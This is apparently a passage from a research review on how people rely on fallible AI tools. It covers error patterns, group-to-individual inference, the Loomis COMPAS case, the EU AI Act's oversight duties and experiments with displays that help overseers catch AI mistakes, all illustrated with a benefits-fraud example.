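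Researchers have tried many ways to reduce algorithm aversion. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025), a meta-analysis of 32 experiments, found that these methods lower it modestly, with an overall effect size of 0.23.

Whether an agency should want to reduce algorithm aversion depends on what staff are rejecting. According to *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, some researchers use the term only when the algorithm is recognisably the best option, while others apply it to any basic disapproval of an algorithm. In the benefits example, 99 of the 189 flags are wrong, so an official who sees some of these errors may reasonably become warier. But it would be a mistake to stop using the tool to choose which files to review, because almost half of the flagged claims are fraudulent, compared with 1% of all claims.

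### Mistakes on easy and hard tasks

Generative AI systems can fail at tasks that people find easy and succeed at ones they find hard. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether failures on easy tasks make people less willing to use a tool than failures on hard tasks do. The 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams from written instructions. Depending on the group, the tool failed once, three times or five times, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, which would earn them 50 cents if it produced the right diagram.

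The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. If participants had expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had just seen, the chance to use it would have been worth about 45, 35 and 25 cents. They bid cautiously even after one error, but further errors lowered their bids by less than the tool's record justified. Some of that caution may have come from doubts about their own ability, since they had to write the instructions. Every group saw at least one error, so the experiment cannot show how much the first error mattered.

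Errors on easy diagrams did not reduce bids significantly more than errors on hard ones (the averages were 23 and 25 cents). This seems to conflict with a 2026 conference abstract by Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, who found in four experiments that people relied less on algorithms after seeing them make blatant mistakes. They call a mistake blatant if even people with limited expertise confidently recognise it. The two results are compatible if people respond to how obvious a mistake is rather than how easy the task was. Anthis and colleagues believe the errors on their easy and hard diagrams were about equally noticeable.

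A trainer who wants a memorable mistake to show staff will probably choose a blatant one, such as when the tool flagged a claimant for undeclared income that the claimant had declared on the first page of the form. Staff who see that file may think worse of the tool than if they had seen a typical mistake.

### The mistakes people happen to meet

Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues found in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) that the kind of mistakes a tool makes can matter as much as the number. Their 46 participants read lists of symptoms and decided whether each patient had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, first alone and then with advice from an AI tool. Everyone used two tools. The researchers had trained one on equal numbers of patients with each disease and the other mostly on patients with dengue. This class imbalance made the second tool diagnose dengue too often. Participants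 had read that dengue is very rare in Europe.

Each tool gave right advice in 30 cases and wrong advice in 30. When participants' first answer was wrong and the tool was right, they switched to the tool's answer 55% of the time on average with the balanced tool, but only 12% with the unbalanced one. When their first answer was right and the tool was wrong, they kept their answer 58% of the time with the balanced tool and 75% with the unbalanced one. The researchers suggest that some people noticed the unbalanced tool's bias and stopped relying on it, even when its advice was good.

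The researchers chose equal numbers of right and wrong predictions for each set of 60 cases so that they could measure reliance on both. Anyone who judged the tools from those cases alone would have greatly underestimated their accuracy. On a full set of test cases, the balanced tool was right 82% of the time and the unbalanced one 73%.

People can see a biased sample of cases just by doing their ordinary work. In the benefits example, officials who review only flagged files will see the 99 honest claimants the tool wrongly flagged but not the 10 fraudulent ones it cleared, and will find that the tool is wrong in more than half of the files they review. An auditor who rechecks the cleared claims will find about one mistake in every 981 files. Both are right about the files they see, but neither can work out the tool's overall accuracy from those files alone.

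Appeals can further distort which mistakes people see. If officials wrongly refuse some honest claimants, the mistakes that come to light will be those affecting people who had the time, confidence or legal help to appeal. A training course built from successful appeals would leave out the wrongly refused claimants who gave up.

Luck also matters when officials see only a few cases. If many officials each reviewed five randomly chosen flags, about one in 25 would find that all five claimants were honest, and about one in 40 would find that all five were fraudulent. The two groups would have very different opinions of the same tool.

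### Turning errors into patterns

An agency can collect a large number of errors and look for what they have in common, rather than rely on whichever errors staff happen to come across. Many will be one-offs, but others will belong to a failure pattern, which *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (Cabrera, Druck and colleagues, 2021) calls a "systematic failure".

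One method is to ask the people who use an AI to describe in a sentence how or why it went wrong. Developers then look for common themes in the reports and test whether each suspected pattern is real. This works only if users can see the AI's output and understand the information it had. Staff who check advance payments for the Department for Work and Pensions could not write such reports, because they do not know which cases a model picked.

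Not every pattern is worth teaching. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, use two measures to choose between them:

- Coverage = errors in the group ÷ all of the tool's errors
- Error ratio = wrong cases in the group ÷ right cases in the group

Suppose 400 of the 10,000 claimants in the benefits example are self-employed, and 60 of the tool's 109 errors concern them. The group's coverage is 60 ÷ 109, or 55%. The tool is right about the other 340 people in the group, so the error ratio is 60 ÷ 340, or 0.18. The table compares this group with a very broad one and a very narrow one.

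| Group | Claims | Errors | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All claimants | 10,000 | 109 | 100% | 0.01 |
| Self-employed claimants | 400 | 60 | 55% | 0.18 |
| Self-employed claimants who moved house last month | 10 | 6 | 6% | 1.5 |

The first group includes every error but doesn't help officials find them. The tool is usually wrong about the third group, but officials would have to memorise many such groups to catch most of the errors. The second group is a useful compromise because it contains more than half of the errors in only 4% of the claims.

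Stringham and colleagues set a minimum error ratio of 0.5 in their own tests, which means the AI is wrong at least one time in three. The self-employed group would not meet this threshold. But they say the right threshold depends on the stakes, and highly accurate models may need a lower one. A benefits agency would have good reason to choose a lower threshold.

The tool's error ratio also depends on which claims the agency counts. Across all claims, it is 109 ÷ 9,891, or about 0.01. Among flagged claims alone, it is 99 ÷ 90, or 1.1. An official who sees only flagged claims needs the second ratio.

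Neither measure distinguishes false positives from false negatives, although officials should respond to them in opposite ways. In this example, the tool missed only 10 fraudulent claims in total, so in at least 50 of the 60 errors, it must have wrongly flagged an honest self-employed person. A description for staff should therefore say that the tool often wrongly flags self-employed claimants, not just that it is unreliable about them.

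### Teaching the patterns

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, developed a way to find groups of cases automatically, describe them in words and teach the descriptions to users. They first record how well people do a task alone and when those people choose to use the AI's answer. Software then converts each case into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar cases close together, and looks for clusters in which people would do better if they relied on the AI either more or less than they do now. The clusters therefore depend on people's weaknesses as well as the AI's.

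Next, a language model describes each cluster by comparing cases inside it with cases outside it. The software searches for counterexamples, such as a case that fits the description but lies outside the cluster, and the language model revises the description. For one cluster of road photographs, the final description was night-time driving on clear, uncongested highways.

The teaching starts with a card that gives the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy on some types of case. In each lesson, the user first attempts a single example and learns whether they and the AI were right. The user then reads a description of the cluster the example came from, sees how well people and the AI do on such cases, and can look through more of them. After the last lesson, users repeat the ones they got wrong.

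The researchers tested the lessons on two tasks. In the first, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs with help from an image-recognition model. In the second, they answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, with help from the language model GPT-3.5-turbo.

| Correct answers | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
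| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People with the AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with the AI, after the lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |

People who took the lessons scored about five percentage points higher on the traffic lights than people who used the AI without them, and also did better than the AI alone. Learning about the AI's failures did not put them off using it. They chose to use its answer in 25.5% of cases, compared with 16.5% for people who had no lessons, although that difference could be due to chance. Simplified lessons that used a different grouping method did not produce a significant improvement.

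The lessons made no difference on the exam questions. People and the AI had been about equally good at spotting traffic lights, so a user who knew when to ignore the AI could reasonably rely on their own judgment. On the exam, people working alone got only about half of the questions right, so someone who correctly suspects that the AI is wrong about an anatomy question may still not know the answer.

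### Predicting when the AI will fail

Stringham and colleagues checked whether the exam lessons had failed because GPT-3.5-turbo's errors had no pattern. They grouped the questions by subject and found that the errors did have one. In the mathematics section, every subject had an error ratio above 0.5.

The descriptions were a more likely cause. The researchers rated, from 1 to 5, how well automatically written descriptions matched failure patterns they already knew about. Mozannar and colleagues' method averaged 3.25 at best. Simply giving a language model all the errors and asking what they had in common often did better, averaging up to about 4.5. The researchers say that a description rated 3 often leaves out something important and can be misleading.

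They also thought the exam score was the wrong way to judge the lessons, since it depends on whether people know the answers. They asked 20 people whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions. The participants then studied Mozannar and colleagues' descriptions and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 became better at predicting when the AI would fail. People without a graduate background in computer science improved by 20 percentage points on average, and those with one improved by 11.

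The results varied greatly between subjects, as these examples show.

| Subject | Correct predictions before lessons | Correct predictions after lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Anatomy | 50% | 40% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Predictions improved for nine subjects, eight of which the lessons had specifically mentioned. They got worse for four, where people seem to have matched questions to descriptions that did not really apply. Benefits officials could make the same mistake. An official who has learned that the tool often wrongly flags self-employed claimants might dismiss a correct flag on an agency worker whose income also varies from month to month. The percentages for individual subjects are not very reliable, though, because each subject had so few questions.

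There are also reasons to be cautious about the overall improvement. Everyone took the lessons and saw the same questions twice, so part of the gain may have come from practice. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. The researchers had first tried recruiting online, but even after rewriting the instructions, they trusted only two of six people to have understood the task. An agency could have similar trouble with staff who click through a compulsory training course.

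### Better descriptions and newer models

Accurate descriptions of where an AI tends to fail can help people catch its errors and rely on it appropriately. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) found this in three kinds of task, according to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*. By contrast, a general warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. These findings fit the argument in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) that people judge better when someone points them to a few relevant features of a case and explains how to use them.

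The study by Cabrera, Perer and Hong used simulated AI models and descriptions, as Mozannar and colleagues point out. Its result therefore supports giving people good descriptions, but an agency would still have to find its own tool's failure patterns and describe them correctly.

The real models in these experiments are old. The image-recognition model uses a design from 2015, and GPT-3.5-turbo dates from 2023. Current language models make far fewer mistakes on such exam questions, so the weaknesses participants learned about are out of date.

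Better models may also have fewer error patterns to teach users. Stringham and colleagues compared GPT-3.5-turbo with GPT-4o, a stronger model from 2024, on school mathematics problems. GPT-3.5-turbo had five types of problem with an error ratio of at least 0.5, which together covered 38% of its errors. GPT-4o had one, which covered 11%. Users would have less to memorise with GPT-4o, but no warning about 89% of its errors.

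An agency would need to update its lessons whenever the tool changed. Officials who had learned to distrust a tool's flags on older claimants, for example, could keep rejecting those flags after a retrained version of the tool had fixed the problem.

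## What can a group's error rate say about one person?

An official who knows that a fraud tool often wrongly flags self-employed people still has to decide about one self-employed claimant. Faigman, Monahan and Slobogin (2014), in *Group to Individual (G2i) Inference in Scientific Expert Testimony*, call this step from group data to a single case "G2i". An error rate helps the official judge how far to trust a flag and whether to check the claim. It cannot show whether this claimant is honest, and the rate depends on which group the official chooses to look at.

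### General findings and particular cases

Faigman and colleagues distinguish framework evidence, which describes a general scientific finding, from diagnostic evidence, which applies the finding to the case in court. For example, psychologists can explain to jurors that witnesses are less reliable when a weapon distracts them or when the suspect is of another race. Almost all researchers in the field agree that this work does not allow an expert to say that a particular witness is mistaken, or even to give a percentage chance of it.

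Courts are inconsistent about whether they want experts to address the particular witness. A federal court in Alabama let an expert explain the research but barred any discussion of the witnesses in the case. A North Carolina court approved the exclusion of another expert because the expert had no opinion on whether the witness was reliable.

An AI tool's error rate is framework evidence. A flag is closer to diagnostic evidence, because it applies a pattern found in past claims to one person. Faigman and colleagues argue that courts should admit diagnostic evidence only if the framework evidence behind it is also admissible. By that standard, an agency that doesn't know how often its tool's flags are wrong has little basis for relying on any one of them.

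### One claimant, four error rates

Suppose one of the 189 flagged claimants in the benefits example is a self-employed woman who changed her bank account last month. She belongs to several groups, and the tool's error rate differs between them.

| Group | Flagged | Honest | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claimants | 189 | 99 | 52% |
| Self-employed claimants | 72 | 54 | 75% |
| Claimants with a new bank account | 45 | 9 | 20% |
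| Self-employed claimants with a new bank account | 4 | 2 | 50% |

All four rates are correct, but an official who looked only at the second row would think the flag was probably a mistake, while one who looked only at the third would think it was probably right. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes Hans Reichenbach's 1949 statement that an individual may belong to many reference classes, "from which different probabilities will result".

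The narrowest group has the most in common with the claimant, but it contains only four flagged people. If one more of them had been fraudulent, the rate would have been 25% instead of 50%. Narrowing the group further, by details such as her age and town, would eventually leave only her, with no past cases to learn from.

Some writers doubt that there is a right answer. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* treats probabilities as constructed by models and argues that the reference class problem is not really a problem. It mainly troubles theories that give every event one true probability. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010) points out that valid medical methods can give the same patient very different risks, and suggests that patients may not have a single true risk. The official still has to act on some figure,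 but seeing only one row of the table would hide how much that figure depends on the choice of reference class.

Two machine-learning models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about the same person, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied it using more than 17,500 releases from prisons in Catalonia, where staff have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending. Similarly accurate models agreed about individual inmates substantially more often than they would in the mathematical worst case. Where the models disagree, Singh and Castillo propose giving the inmate the lowest risk that any of them assigns. A benefits agency could likewise clear a claimant whenever at least one of several equally accurate models did. It would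 wrongly flag fewer honest people but miss more fraud.

Developers sometimes check that a risk score is calibrated within groups. For example, 70% of the men and 70% of the women who score 70% should reoffend. Developers hope the score then means the same thing for everyone. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) objects that this follows only if sex is the right reference class for the people concerned. Anyone who had a general method for finding the right class could look up its rate and would not need the check.

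### Eric Loomis's risk score

The best-known legal dispute over group data is *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. The case began with a drive-by shooting. Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent.

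The sentencing judge received a background report that included results from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending from a defendant's criminal file and an interview. COMPAS shows three bars, each on a scale of one to ten, for pretrial misconduct, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three. The report included a warning that the scores were not intended to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender should go to prison.

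The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". The judge then ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. Loomis received two consecutive sentences totaling six years in prison and five under supervision.

Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS had violated his right to due process. He could not check its accuracy, because the developer, Northpointe, treated its calculations as a trade secret. COMPAS also took his sex into account. Finally, he argued that he was entitled to an individual sentence, and the judge had relied on how a group of other people behaved. His expert witness compared COMPAS to the methods car insurers use to sort drivers into risk groups. The reference class problem arose here too. The witness pointed out that the judge, who relied on the tool, did not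 know whether it had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

Northpointe's guide for practitioners described risk assessment as "about predicting group behavior". According to the state's corrections department, someone who has never been violent can get a medium or high score for violence if they are young and unemployed, were first arrested at an early age, and have a history of failing under supervision.

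The Supreme Court justices unanimously rejected Loomis's appeal. They reasoned that judges could consider a group-based score alongside other information when sentencing an individual. The score must not be the deciding factor, and judges must explain what else supports the sentence. Loomis's judge had said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the justices accepted that the score had carried little or no weight.

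The ruling lets judges consider a score when they assess whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, but not use it to determine whether the offender goes to prison. These two uses are hard to separate, because a judge who considers an offender unsafe to supervise in the community will usually send them to prison.

The justices also required a written warning in every background report that includes COMPAS scores. As well as listing the limits on how judges may use the scores, it should make these points:

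- The developer has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how COMPAS weighs its factors and calculates its scores.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, "not a particular high-risk individual".
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
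- COMPAS was designed for the corrections department's decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The second point is correct in that no score could show whether Loomis would reoffend. But a judge could take it to mean that the score contains no information about him, which would be wrong if people with high scores reoffend more often. The warning also contains no error rate, so judges learn that the tool makes mistakes but not what share of the people it rates as high-risk never reoffend.

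### Whether the warning changes decisions

*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) argues that the warning is unlikely to make judges sceptical, because they have little ability to evaluate risk tools and tend to anchor on a score once they see it. Some experimental support comes from Engel and Grgić-Hlača's 2021 study *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, which Max Planck Law summarises under the same title. The researchers gave 878 Americans with jury experience fifty past cases, each with a machine prediction, and knew whether each defendant had reoffended within two years.

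The Wisconsin warnings changed participants' estimates of how likely defendants were to reoffend, and how confident they were. The warnings did not change bail decisions or make participants better at identifying the defendants who reoffended. Rewriting the warnings in plain language and adding that the predictions had low accuracy made essentially no difference. Rechkemmer and Yin found a similar gap between belief and behaviour when they tested confidence scores.

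Engel and Grgić-Hlača eventually got people to follow the advice less by combining feedback, payment for correct answers and strong graphical warnings, but participants mostly rejected the advice when it was closer to the truth. The experiment tested lay people on bail decisions with nobody's freedom at stake, so it does not prove that judges ignore the warning at sentencing. Still, it gives an agency good reason to doubt that a paragraph about "group data" on the screen would help staff find the wrongly flagged claimants.

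### A margin of error for one person

Some psychologists have gone further than the Wisconsin justices and argued that risk tools are too imprecise to use on individuals at all. Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke made this case in 2007, partly with data from the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, which sorts violent offenders into nine categories. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (Imrey and Dawid, 2015) describes their method. About 35% of people in the fifth category had been violent again. A standard formula gave a 95% confidence interval of 27% to 44%, which is a range of plausible values for the true rate.

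To calculate a margin of error for one person in that category, Hart, Michie and Cooke then replaced the number of people studied in the formula with 1, and the interval widened to between 3% and 91%. They concluded that results for individuals were "virtually meaningless". In *Authors' reply* (2007), they stressed that precision mattered because evaluators were using tools built from group data to make life-and-death decisions about individuals.

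The same formula applied to a group in which 20% of people reoffend gives the following intervals.

| Number of people put into the formula | 95% interval around 20% |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% to 23% |
| 100 | 13% to 29% |
| 1 | 1% to 87% |

The first two rows show that studying more people narrows the uncertainty about a group's rate. The last row does not describe anything, because the observed rate in a sample of one can only be 0% or 100%, depending on whether that person was violent. Mossman and Sellke (2007), in *Avoiding errors about ‘margins of error’*, objected that the formula has no meaning when someone replaces the real sample size with 1. They also asked what "individual risk" could refer to if all we know about a person is which group they belong to.

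Hart and Cooke later applied a more conventional method, logistic regression, to data on 90 sex offenders and again found very wide intervals. Mossman (2015) replied in *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities* that a larger dataset would have narrowed them. An estimate based on 90 people can be too rough to use, but the remedy is to study more people.

### What a 20% risk justifies

Even if researchers knew that exactly 20% of a group reoffends, no individual outcome could match that rate. If a person who reoffends is scored 1 and one who doesn't is scored 0, a forecast of 0.2 is either too low by 0.8 or too high by 0.2. Nor could any forecaster be 95% sure about one person from this group. Predicting "will not reoffend" is right only 80% of the time, so a prediction with 95% reliability has to allow for both outcomes. Skeem and Monahan, in *Current Directions in Violence Risk Assessment*,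 cite Hanson and Howard, who showed that these wide margins arise because only two outcomes are possible, so they can't be used to judge how useful a tool is.

Imrey and Dawid separate a person's outcome from their risk. The outcome is what happens, and the risk is a tendency that nobody observes directly. A group's risk is the average of its members' risks. A rate of 20% could therefore describe 100 people who each have a one in five chance of reoffending, or 20 people who are certain to reoffend and 80 who never will. Counting the reoffenders afterwards would not distinguish between these groups.

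The 20% is still useful for decisions. Mossman imagines two sisters who bet on pennies drawn from a jar in which 20% of the coins come from the Denver mint. A ticket pays $1 if the next penny is from Denver and nothing otherwise. The fair price is 20 cents, although no ticket ever pays 20 cents. A sister who sold a ticket for less or offered to pay more would give the other an advantage. Skeem and Monahan borrow a starker example from Grove and Meehl, in which a prisoner forced to play Russian roulette can choose a revolver with one bullet or one with five. The choice clearly matters, even though the prisoner will play only once.

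The same probability can support one action and count heavily against another. Suppose each claim in a group has a 20% chance of being fraudulent, a review costs £50 and always finds any fraud, and stopping a fraudulent payment saves £500. Reviewing 100 such claims would cost £5,000 and save about £10,000, so the agency has good reason to review them. Refusing all 100 without a review would also stop the fraud, but about 80 honest people would lose their money.

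Mossman and Sellke argue that once policymakers have set a threshold for some action, it makes sense to decide by whether the best estimate is above or below it, even if that estimate is uncertain. This is statistically right, but it leaves open where the threshold should be and whether it is fair to lock someone up because of other people's behaviour. Mossman says he agrees with readers who object to confining people on the principles of rational betting. He also accepts that people with the same score reoffend at different rates in different places, so a rate from one population may mislead in another. This is the reference class problem, which the statisticians' reply does not solve, although it does deal with the individual margin of error.

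Mossman is warier of letting professionals adjust a tool's estimate for individual circumstances. Statistical methods usually outperform unstructured judgment, so he thinks professionals who adjust an estimate should have to prove that their adjustments help. This argument is weaker for benefits than for parole, because an official can often check whether a claimant declared all her income, while no judge can look up whether Loomis will reoffend. If the self-employed woman's bank statements match her claim, the official should give them much more weight than any of the four error rates.

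### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets separate duties for error rates and individual decisions. These duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which the Act allows subject to detailed requirements. High-risk systems include tools that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits and, as Singh and Castillo note, tools that predict reoffending. The Act calls developers "providers" and the organisations that use their systems "deployers".

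| Article | Main duty | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Developers must give deployers instructions that cover the system's accuracy, the circumstances that could affect it and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups | Rates |
| 14 | Developers must design the system so that people can understand its limits, interpret its outputs and override them | Both |
| 15 | Developers must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and declare it in the instructions, along with the measures used | Rates |
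| 86 | Deployers must, on request, explain the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision to the person affected | Single decisions |

Articles 13 and 15 do not prescribe one measure of accuracy for every system. The developer of the benefits tool might declare that it is 98.91% accurate with a false positive rate of 1%, and leave out the false discovery rate of 52.4%. A practical reason for leaving it out is that the developer may not know the base rate of fraud at a particular agency, so the agency would have to calculate the false discovery rate from its own cases. The information on particular groups could help with claimants such as the self-employed woman, but it would not determine which of her groups to use.

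Article 14 covers both kinds of oversight. Overseers must be able to monitor how the system is working, which requires looking across many cases, and to disregard its output in any particular case. The article also mentions automation bias, a tendency to over-rely on the system's output. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so. An official who may override a flag but has no time to read the file would be in that position.

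These duties were due to apply to benefits tools from 2 August 2026. Amendments agreed that year postponed Articles 13, 14 and 15 until 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it depends on the definition of a high-risk system, which the amendments also postponed. It may therefore help claimants little before December 2027. Britain is outside the EU, so the Act does not govern the DWP's use of its model for British claimants.

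Article 86 applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Refusing a benefit could well qualify. The claimant could then ask what part the tool played and what the main elements of the decision were, but the article does not expressly entitle her to the tool's error rate. She might learn that a flag led to the refusal without learning that more than half of the tool's flags are wrong.

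## Which displays help overseers catch the error in the case before them?

A useful display would help an official reject wrong flags without also rejecting right ones. In the benefits example, officials who went from accepting every flag to rejecting every flag were no better at telling right flags from wrong ones. The most informative experiments therefore report results separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong.

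### Confidence in a single case

In Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment, confidence scores for individual cases did not reliably affect whether people followed the model. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, tested whether the way a score is presented makes a difference.

Fifty people with no training in diagnosing skin cancer looked at 15 photographs of skin lesions, three of them cancerous. They decided whether each lesion was cancerous, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. The AI was right about 12 of the 15. Some participants saw only its answer. Others also saw the model's raw percentage, a calibrated percentage that better matched how often the model was right, or a count based on the calibrated percentage.

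| What people saw with the AI's answer | Did they switch to it more often when the AI was surer? | How often they gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| No confidence score | No | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Raw percentage | No | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Calibrated percentage | No | 14 of 23 (61%) |
| Calibrated count | Yes | 12 of 21 (57%) |

The count also helped when the AI agreed with a participant's wrong answer. People who saw no score became 13 points more confident on a 100-point scale, while people who saw the count did not become more confident. But no display reduced over-reliance by a statistically significant amount (last column), though with only about 20 cases in each row, the experiment could have missed a fairly large effect.

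A display that communicates confidence well could make an AI's confident mistakes more persuasive. In one case, 86% of participants initially recognised a melanoma as cancer. The AI called it benign, with a raw confidence of 94%, and after seeing its answer only 46% still said it was cancer. Even a perfectly calibrated AI is wrong in six out of 100 cases when it is 94% sure.

The wording of the count is also confusing. For a confidence of 72%, it began with "In 100 samples like this, AI would predict 72 to be benign", then gave 51 of those 72 as actually benign. The researchers got 51 by multiplying 100 by 72% twice. But if "samples like this" means lesions with the same score, the AI would call all 100 benign, because benign is the likelier answer for each, and 72 of them would be. "Of 100 lesions with this score, 72 are benign and 28 are cancerous" would be clearer.

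Someone who divides 51 by 72 gets about 71%, which is close to the correct figure, but someone who notices only the 51 and the 100 will think the AI is guessing. Multiplying by the confidence twice also exaggerates differences between cases. Confidences of 95% and 60% turn into 90 and 36 correct predictions out of 100, so a gap of 35 becomes 54. This exaggeration may be why people responded to the AI's confidence only when they saw the count. If so, the experiment is weak evidence for frequency formats in general, and an agency should test a plainer count before relying on the result.

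### Evidence without a verdict

A display can also show the facts an AI found and leave out its conclusion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Human-AI Complementarity* with people checking whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence score.

The AI fact-checker was right about 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, while people working alone averaged 75.1%. But people did better than the AI on the 280 sentences for which its confidence was 62% or lower, where it was right only 60.5% of the time. The researchers therefore let the AI decide the sentences it was sure about and looked for the best way to help people with the rest. They tested nine displays against no help, giving each to a separate group of about 70 people. The table shows how often people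 were right about the 280 sentences with some of these displays.

| What people saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |
| Two AI arguments for opposite verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

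The quotations helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when it was right, but did enough harm when it was wrong that there was no significant improvement overall. People also did significantly worse than with no help when they saw a wrong verdict with only a confidence score. Search results without selected quotations made no difference, which suggests that the benefit came from finding the relevant passage.

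The researchers then combined the AI's confident verdicts with majority votes from people who had seen the quotations. This combination judged 91.3% of all the sentences correctly, significantly better than the AI alone. The confidence score determined which cases people should check, but the people checking them never saw the score.

In a benefits office, an evidence display might put an employer's payroll record next to the income a claimant declared, without the words "high fraud risk". The DWP already hides its model's risk score from the staff who review advances, so such a display would fit their current practice. The choice of evidence could still reveal the model's verdict. If the display only showed suspicious records, officials would soon learn to treat it as an accusation whenever it appeared.

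The benefit may not last either. In a later round, people from the same pool were more practised, and those working alone judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly. The quotations no longer improved accuracy on the difficult sentences, and the full output with verdict and confidence now significantly reduced it. Officials who read claims every day may be more like these practised checkers than the beginners whom the quotations helped.

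Another display shows the AI's second choice alongside its first. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people the two answers that GPT-5-mini rated most likely, with a short explanation of each. They used this display for the questions where the model was least confident, drawn from tasks ranging from science to spotting deceptive behaviour by an AI. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points where the model's first choice was right, and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. People tended to fixate on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

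Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance, but when the model was wrong, people did no worse than they would have alone. The quotations in the fact-checking study produced a similar pattern. Both displays helped people accept good advice, but neither clearly helped them catch the AI's mistakes. The fact-checking result is still useful because the displays with a full explanation and a verdict did cause harm.

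Xu and colleagues also found that, on the questions about deceptive behaviour, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Sending people the least confident cases to check would therefore not have found more of the errors than sending them random cases.

It also didn't help to divide these questions into smaller parts and ask people about the parts the model was unsure of. In one kind of case, the model divided a conversation about gardening into questions about gardening, but included none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. A fraud tool could mislead an official in the same way if it broke a claim down into checks on dates and amounts but left out whether the claimant had an innocent explanation.

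### Making people think before they accept

Doctors and pilots use checklists and deliberate pauses to avoid acting on a first impression. Psychologists call these cognitive forcing functions. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested them with people using AI advice, for example by having them make their own decision before seeing the AI's or making them wait to see it. These measures reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations of the advice, but people disliked the ones that worked best.

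Deciding on an answer before seeing the AI's is not enough by itself to prevent errors. All of Cao and colleagues' participants did this, and they still abandoned a right answer for a wrong one in 46 of 86 cases. They might have switched even more often without deciding first, but the experiment had no comparison group to test this.

A more recent experiment, by Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (January 2026), used questions instead of delays. The 214 participants reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising product reviews. The researchers planted an error in three of the plans, and each error carried over into the draft. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to choose the most important step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third answered both questions, and a fourth answered neither.

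The group prompted to look for assumptions judged the drafts most accurately and missed the fewest errors. It did significantly better than the group prompted to consider what might go wrong, but not significantly better than the group that had no prompt. This is weak evidence that the prompt to look for assumptions works, because an agency would be choosing between adding a prompt and keeping its existing screen.

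The paper's statistical model contradicts the simple comparison. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, the odds of an accurate judgment are less than half as high with the assumptions prompt as with no prompt. The model also shows higher accuracy on tasks with planted errors, although the raw results show lower accuracy on those tasks. Someone may have coded right and wrong judgments the wrong way round. If so, the adjusted result would favour the prompt, but the published figures do not show whether this happened.

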